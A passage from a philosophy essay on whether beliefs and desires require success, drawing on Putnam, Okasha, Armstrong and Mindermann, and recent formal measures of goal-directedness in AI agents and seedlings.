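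The reply fails for the Weather Watchers because their whole species is incapable of acting. An argument of Putnam's makes this result look arbitrary. He imagines that one super-spartan gives up the group's ideals, begins to wince, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. Someone who thinks a species can feel pain only if some of its members show it must now accept that all super-spartans feel pain, but would have had to deny this if that one man had never lived. Requiring a majority to act successfully does not remove the problem. If 49 in every 100 Weather Watchers grew limbs and used them successfully, the other 51 would still have no desires, but if two more did the same, all 100 would have them.

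The reply's implications for Nora's duplicate are unclear. If being human requires human parents, the duplicate belongs to no kind and so has no desires. If an exact physical likeness is enough, the duplicate counts as human, but the defender then needs another answer for a creature that is like nothing else and lasts only a minute.

### Success as a way to begin

The remaining reply is that success is how people come to attribute beliefs and desires. Putnam's comparison with polio supports this. Doctors first identified the disease by its symptoms. Once they knew that a virus caused it, they could discover that some patients with all the symptoms did not have polio and that others with none did. Similarly, observers might first recognise desires in creatures that get what they want, learn which inner states are responsible, and then find the same states in a creature that never gets what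 it wants. Putnam warns against confusing what is required for people to talk about pain with what is required for anyone to be in pain.

Putnam also suggests how scientists might find such states. Suppose they detect waves from human brains that a simple code turns into the person's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned waves from a super-super-spartan's brain into coherent English about unbearable pain, chance would be a very poor explanation. He allows that later evidence could overturn the conclusion that super-super-spartans feel pain, for example if other waves showed that they were playing a trick.

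This method would be harder to use on the Weather Watchers, whose brains may be nothing like ours. Atheist Ethicist compares their desires to a force that another force always cancels. Such a force could exist, but nobody would have reason to believe in it. That limits what outsiders can know, but a Weather Watcher hoping for rain could presumably notice its own hope.

The comparison with pain has a weakness, though. A pain hurts whatever it leads to, but a desire also has to be about something, so we need to explain why a Weather Watcher's hope is about rain and not about the dark clouds that come with it. Strawson could answer that the Weather Watcher would be pleased to imagine rain falling from a clear sky, but not dark clouds that brought no rain. If that is enough to make the hope about rain, a desire doesn't need success to be about something either.

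This reply no longer excludes any of the examples. A defender could make the slightly stronger claim that nothing would have beliefs or desires unless some creature, somewhere, mostly succeeded. This claim excludes only a universe in which everyone is like the Weather Watchers, and it is hard to see how the existence of successful creatures on another planet could affect whether a Weather Watcher can want rain.

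The weaker versions of the requirement do not exclude the seedling either. They exclude Okrent's iron bar, but only because it has no ends, so it would be excluded no matter how often a creature had to succeed.

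## Whether success can be judged before a goal is chosen

The unlucky man counts as a failure because he wants the glass and doesn't get it. But we could also describe him as wanting to bring down shelves, pull handles off taps and fall over on his way to the door. On that description he succeeds four times out of five. Unless something limits which goals we may attribute to him, the success requirement can't exclude him or anyone else. The requirement's critics have the same problem, because they must say what he wants before they can present him as a believer who never succeeds.

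### Any behaviour succeeds at some goal

Computer scientists often write a goal as a reward function R, which gives a number to each act a system could perform in each situation. Let π(s) be what the system does in situation s.

1. Let R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 otherwise.
2. The system then earns 1 in every situation, and no behaviour could earn more, so it succeeds perfectly at R.

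This works for the seedling, for Nora and for the iron bar, which gets a 1 for rusting in damp air. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. She is discussing the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that a system need not be goal-directed just because it can be described as maximizing something. If we swap the 1 and the 0, every system also fails completely at some goal.

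One could reply that a goal has to be an outcome, not merely the performance of certain acts. This requirement excludes the reward function in the proof, but it is still too weak, because being covered in rust is an outcome that the bar reaches.

### Persistence and plasticity

An older remedy is to examine how a system reaches an end. Gerd Sommerhoff proposed a version in 1950, and Ernest Nagel defended one in 1977. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) explains that Nagel looked for two features, plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach the end from different starting points and by different routes. It has persistence if it keeps heading for the end despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent.

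The seedling has both features. According to the posture equation, its tip will settle at the same angle whether the stem starts upright or leaning away from the lamp, if enough of the stem is still growing. If someone turns the pot, the new growth bends back. The goal in the two-line proof fails this test because a system can't be diverted from doing whatever it does.

A marble in a bowl seems to have both features too. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it is released, even if someone flicks it on the way down. Nagel didn't think the marble had a goal, so he followed Sommerhoff in adding a third requirement, called orthogonality. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure, but its purpose is to exclude processes that follow from a physical law alone. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, so that only the system's organization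 connects them. The marble fails this requirement because its position on the side of the bowl determines how hard gravity pulls it back. In a plant, light from the left could make either side grow faster, and roots that turn away from blue light respond to it in the opposite way to shoots.

This difference is real but hard to state precisely. The pull on the marble also depends on the shape of the bowl, since a marble on an upturned bowl would roll away from the centre. If the bowl is part of the system, one could say that the system's organization connects the disturbance with the correction after all. The seedling's growth also follows from physical laws, only in a more complicated way.

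Okasha thinks attempts to define goals by such features have failed, partly because they can't identify a single goal. His example, from Larry Wright, is freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright said experiments with artificial light show that their goal is constant light, although they benefit from something else that varies with light. Wright thought this was oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely safety from predators.

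The same method seems to help decide whether the seedling wants light or sugar. The bending stem compensates if someone moves the lamp, but not if someone removes the carbon dioxide from the air, so its persistence is evidence that the goal is light. But by the same reasoning, the case of the blue and red lamps is evidence that the goal is blue light rather than light that the leaves can use. If we continue in this way, we will end up describing the goal as roughly what the phototropins detect.

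Testing for persistence also gives the wrong result for some people and animals. Okasha points out that a salmon can head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. People often give up or change their minds when they meet an obstacle, but they had a goal before they gave up. Someone defending a purely behavioural test can appeal to what the salmon or the person would have done in other circumstances, but Okasha thinks it is better to look inside the system.

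He suggests that goal-directed processes may share an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. If so, the salmon can have a goal it never reaches. If they share no such state, he thinks they may be alike only in how they seem to us. Psychologists have found that from an early age people see purpose where there is none, and philosophers who find it obvious that a plant has a goal and a marble does not may be doing the same.

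Evolution could also supply a goal before anyone looks at what an individual does. In his earlier book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argued that biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness. Wilson objects in a review of the book that few organisms would meet this condition if we applied it strictly. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria make the plant's male parts sterile, which helps those genes to spread. Okasha says that male sterility is not a goal of the plant. Wilson replies that we could just as well say the plant tolerates it, or has decided on balance to put up with it. Almost any trait can be made to fit the plant's goals if we tell a rich enough story about what the plant wants.

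### The same behaviour with opposite desires

In all these cases the observer has to find a goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is worse if the observer also has to find out how rational the agent is. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the use of a program to infer what a person wants from what the person does.

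They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the person wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the behaviour π, so any pair for which p(R) = π fits the evidence. For every planner there is an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R)

It follows that

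−p(−R) = p(R) = π

So if a rational agent with certain desires fits the behaviour, an anti-rational agent with the opposite desires fits it equally well.

Suppose Nora walks to the cupboard for tea. One observer says she wants tea and does what she thinks will get it. Another says she wants above all to avoid tea and always does what she thinks will most frustrate her desires. Both expect her to open the cupboard and to buy more tea when it runs out. Earlier we could rule out a strange reading of Nora because it gave her a belief that her state did not indicate. We can't rule out the second observer's reading that way, because both observers agree she believes there is tea in the cupboard.

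Watching Nora for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations would not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program.

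They also show that some of the simplest explanations are useless. One combines the reward function from the two-line proof with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. Another uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. A short program can construct either explanation from the behaviour alone, so both are nearly as simple as any explanation of the behaviour could be.

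An explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to say which of the person's acts are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the acceptable explanation is longer. Their other results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They assume a language that can express simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, in short programs.

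Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't get these from observation alone. People agree fairly well about what others want, so they must share some such assumptions. The most natural one is that people mostly do what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. People who act this way will mostly succeed if their beliefs are mostly true and nothing interferes.

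This supports assuming success when we attribute beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show that having them requires success. The result depends on treating the anti-rational Nora, who has desires and satisfies none of them, as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against inferring that someone who failed to reach an achievable goal must have wanted to fail.

A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that the two descriptions of Nora describe the same person. If nothing inside her would make one true and the other false, the minus signs may be only a change of notation, like recording temperatures with the sign reversed. That is a reasonable reply for an agent whose desires and planning are both completely reversed. But it doesn't apply to the unlucky man, whose planning is normal and who fails because of shelves and taps. To work out that he wants the glass, we need only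 assume that he is trying sensibly to get something, which is Cherniak's requirement and not Okrent's.

### Agents and devices

So far we have assumed that the system has some goal. An observer could also decide that it has none, and several formal accounts propose criteria for when that is the better description. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the choice between descriptions as a question of probability. Describing a system as a device means giving a rule for its response to each input, while describing it as an agent means giving a goal and assuming that the system usually picks one of the best actions for reaching it.

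They average over many possible rules and many possible goals. If both kinds of description start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They allowed only four goals, each to reach one of the balloons, and only devices that responded to the square in front and the last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The device description was more probable when the triangle ran in circles. It was also more probable when the triangle followed the walls, because a rule to turn when a wall is ahead explains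 this better than any of the four goals.

We can make the same comparison for the seedling, using invented numbers. Suppose the mechanical description is that a seedling bends toward the side where it gets more blue light, and the goal description is that it does what will get its leaves the most usable light. We give each description a starting probability of one half and assume that, under either, a seedling does something else one time in ten. We put ten seedlings beside an ordinary lamp, and nine bend toward it. Then we put five others between a weak blue lamp on the left and a strong red lamp on the right, and four bend left.

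| Description | Probability of the results with the ordinary lamp | Probability of the results with the two lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: bends toward more blue light | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066 |
| Goal: gets the leaves the most usable light | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 | 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009 |

The results with the ordinary lamp leave the probability of each description at one half. The seedlings succeeded nine times out of ten, but this is not evidence for the goal description, because the mechanism description predicts it equally well. The results with the two lamps then reduce the probability of the goal description to 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0656), or about 0.1 percent.

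But we could have considered a second goal, pointing the stem toward blue light, which predicts the same bends as the mechanism. If we divide the goal description's initial probability equally between the two goals, its final probability is 33 percent. If we give the second goal only a hundredth of that initial probability, the final probability is about 1 percent. The seedlings did the same thing in both calculations, so the difference comes from how probable we considered the second goal before we saw the results.

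Orseau and colleagues know that the answer depends on such choices. In the most general version of their theory, goals and rules with longer descriptions start out less probable. This counts against the goal in the two-line proof, because that goal has to list everything the system does. But when they also take account of computing time, they find that everything may look like an agent, since the theory doesn't count the time an agent needs to work out the best action. They suggest making every goal less probable to compensate.

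A low probability for the agent description also doesn't show that the seedling has no goal. Orseau and colleagues say that every physical system can be described in both ways, and ask how much sense each description makes to an observer. To conclude that the seedling wants nothing, we would also need Bennett's assumption that a good enough mechanical explanation rules out an explanation by desires.

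### Imagined environments

The comparison becomes harder if the observer can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal. The observer could say that the seedlings between the two lamps want usable light and wrongly believe that the blue lamp is the better source. This explanation would predict the same bends as the mechanism.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study attributions in which an observer chooses a goal and beliefs together. The observer imagines an environment that the system might take itself to be in, and an event that counts as success there. Together these form a teleo-environment. Whatever the real environment is like, the observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment.

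This condition alone excludes nothing. For any system whose behaviour involves no chance, there is a teleo-environment in which only that behaviour is best, because a system that departs from it even once can never succeed afterwards. For example, staying still is the best behaviour for a stone in an environment where any movement rules out success. A behaviour that involves chance can never be the only best one, because it is a mixture of behaviours without chance, and if the mixture is best, each of those is just as good. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

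McGregor and colleagues point out that this challenges anyone who hopes to detect agents from their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do. But they don't think their own strange environments make good explanations. They say their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect that the solution involves the limits on what a real system can remember or work out.

Their framework also shows that the beliefs we attribute can depend on the goal. Suppose a robot needs to succeed only once. Its first move has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, which takes it to room X. If the move fails, the robot ends up in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. To succeed on its second move, it must press a red button in room X or a green one in room Y. The robot should press green, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded, so its choice there doesn't matter. An observer who looked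 only at this choice might say that the robot is sure it is in room Y, although there is a 90 percent chance that it is in room X.

### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a score instead of a choice between two descriptions. The score measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They consider every level of competence, so as not to assume that the system pursues the goal well, and at each level they assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.

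In their example, there is cheese to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives a probability of 0.8 to going toward the cheese. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does, minus the same figure for random guessing:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

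A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. Seedlings that bend toward a lamp nine times out of ten score 0.37. But a marble that always rolls toward the bottom of a bowl also scores 0.69 if we treat its direction as a choice, so a high score doesn't distinguish the mouse from the marble.

The score doesn't measure success either. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69 with respect to cheese, because we can predict its movements from where the cheese is just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for a system that does worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned. Defending the success requirement with this measure would mean adding the sign, and so assuming that agents pursue what they want.

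They avoid the two-line proof by defining goals over particular variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaving out the mouse's own movements. That leaves only three possible goals, since the mouse can prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. If they included the movements, any system that behaved without randomness could get the maximum score.

Even with suitable variables, success at an easy goal counts for little. In one experiment, a program had to reach a target area in a small grid without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the best behaviour scored lower for reaching it, because more behaviours would have done well. When they instead scored the behaviour against the goal that fitted it best, the score stayed high. The program went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fitted the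 goal of reaching only those squares, which was narrower than its actual goal.

A system always scores zero with respect to something it can't affect, so a Weather Watcher hoping for rain would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues can still accept that it wants rain, because they say their score measures the evidence that certain variables provide, and a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

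### Whether the measures describe the system or the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own.

Some of their examples involve goals that cannot be reached. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese scores the same as one wandering about. The cat at the empty mousehole would also score zero for catching a mouse if the model contained no mouse. This is a limit of the measure, though it matters less if a zero means only that there is no evidence.

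Their objection about how finely we describe goals seems stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some part of the cheese, or an end to its hunger. These goals can predict the same movements in one maze and different movements in another, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't think there is a general way to decide which to test. The same problem arises for the seedling, whose goal might be light, blue light or sugar.

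Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this to show that different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. But the networks were very simple, and the program saw only their settings, not their activity while they worked. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), one of the papers they criticize, also looks for signs of goal-directedness inside a system, but they say its method uses a network's activity.

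A defender of the measures can accept that a score depends on a model without accepting that it is only about the observer. A mountain's height depends on where we measure from, but once we have chosen sea level, the mountain determines the answer. Similarly, once we have chosen the lamp as the goal and left and right as the options, the seedlings' behaviour determines their score. But the comparison gives no reason to choose one goal over another. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with several agents, without first specifying the goals.

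Researchers studying artificial agents have since tried to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025. Everitt's team first tests what a language model can do, works out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and then measures how close it comes on a given task. A system that failed most of the time could still score well if it used the abilities it had. The method therefore fits better with the view that agents have to try sensibly than with the view that they have to succeed.

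Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine tests of behaviour with a search for inner representations. They cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that less can be learned about an agent's goals from its behaviour when its picture of the world is inaccurate. To find out how a model pictures its world, Arghal and Chen's team studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids toward a goal square. They trained other programs to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Researchers can therefore check whether a move that was wrong for the real grid was right for the grid as the model represented it, which brings the method closer to a test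 of conditional success.

This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard, because the beliefs in the explanation no longer come only from the observer. The goal still comes only from the researchers, who stated it in the model's instructions and knew what to look for. In some grids they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of its runs, and three quarters of its inefficient moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction. Someone who had not seen the instructions might think the model had a weak desire for keys, and would then count some of those moves as successes.
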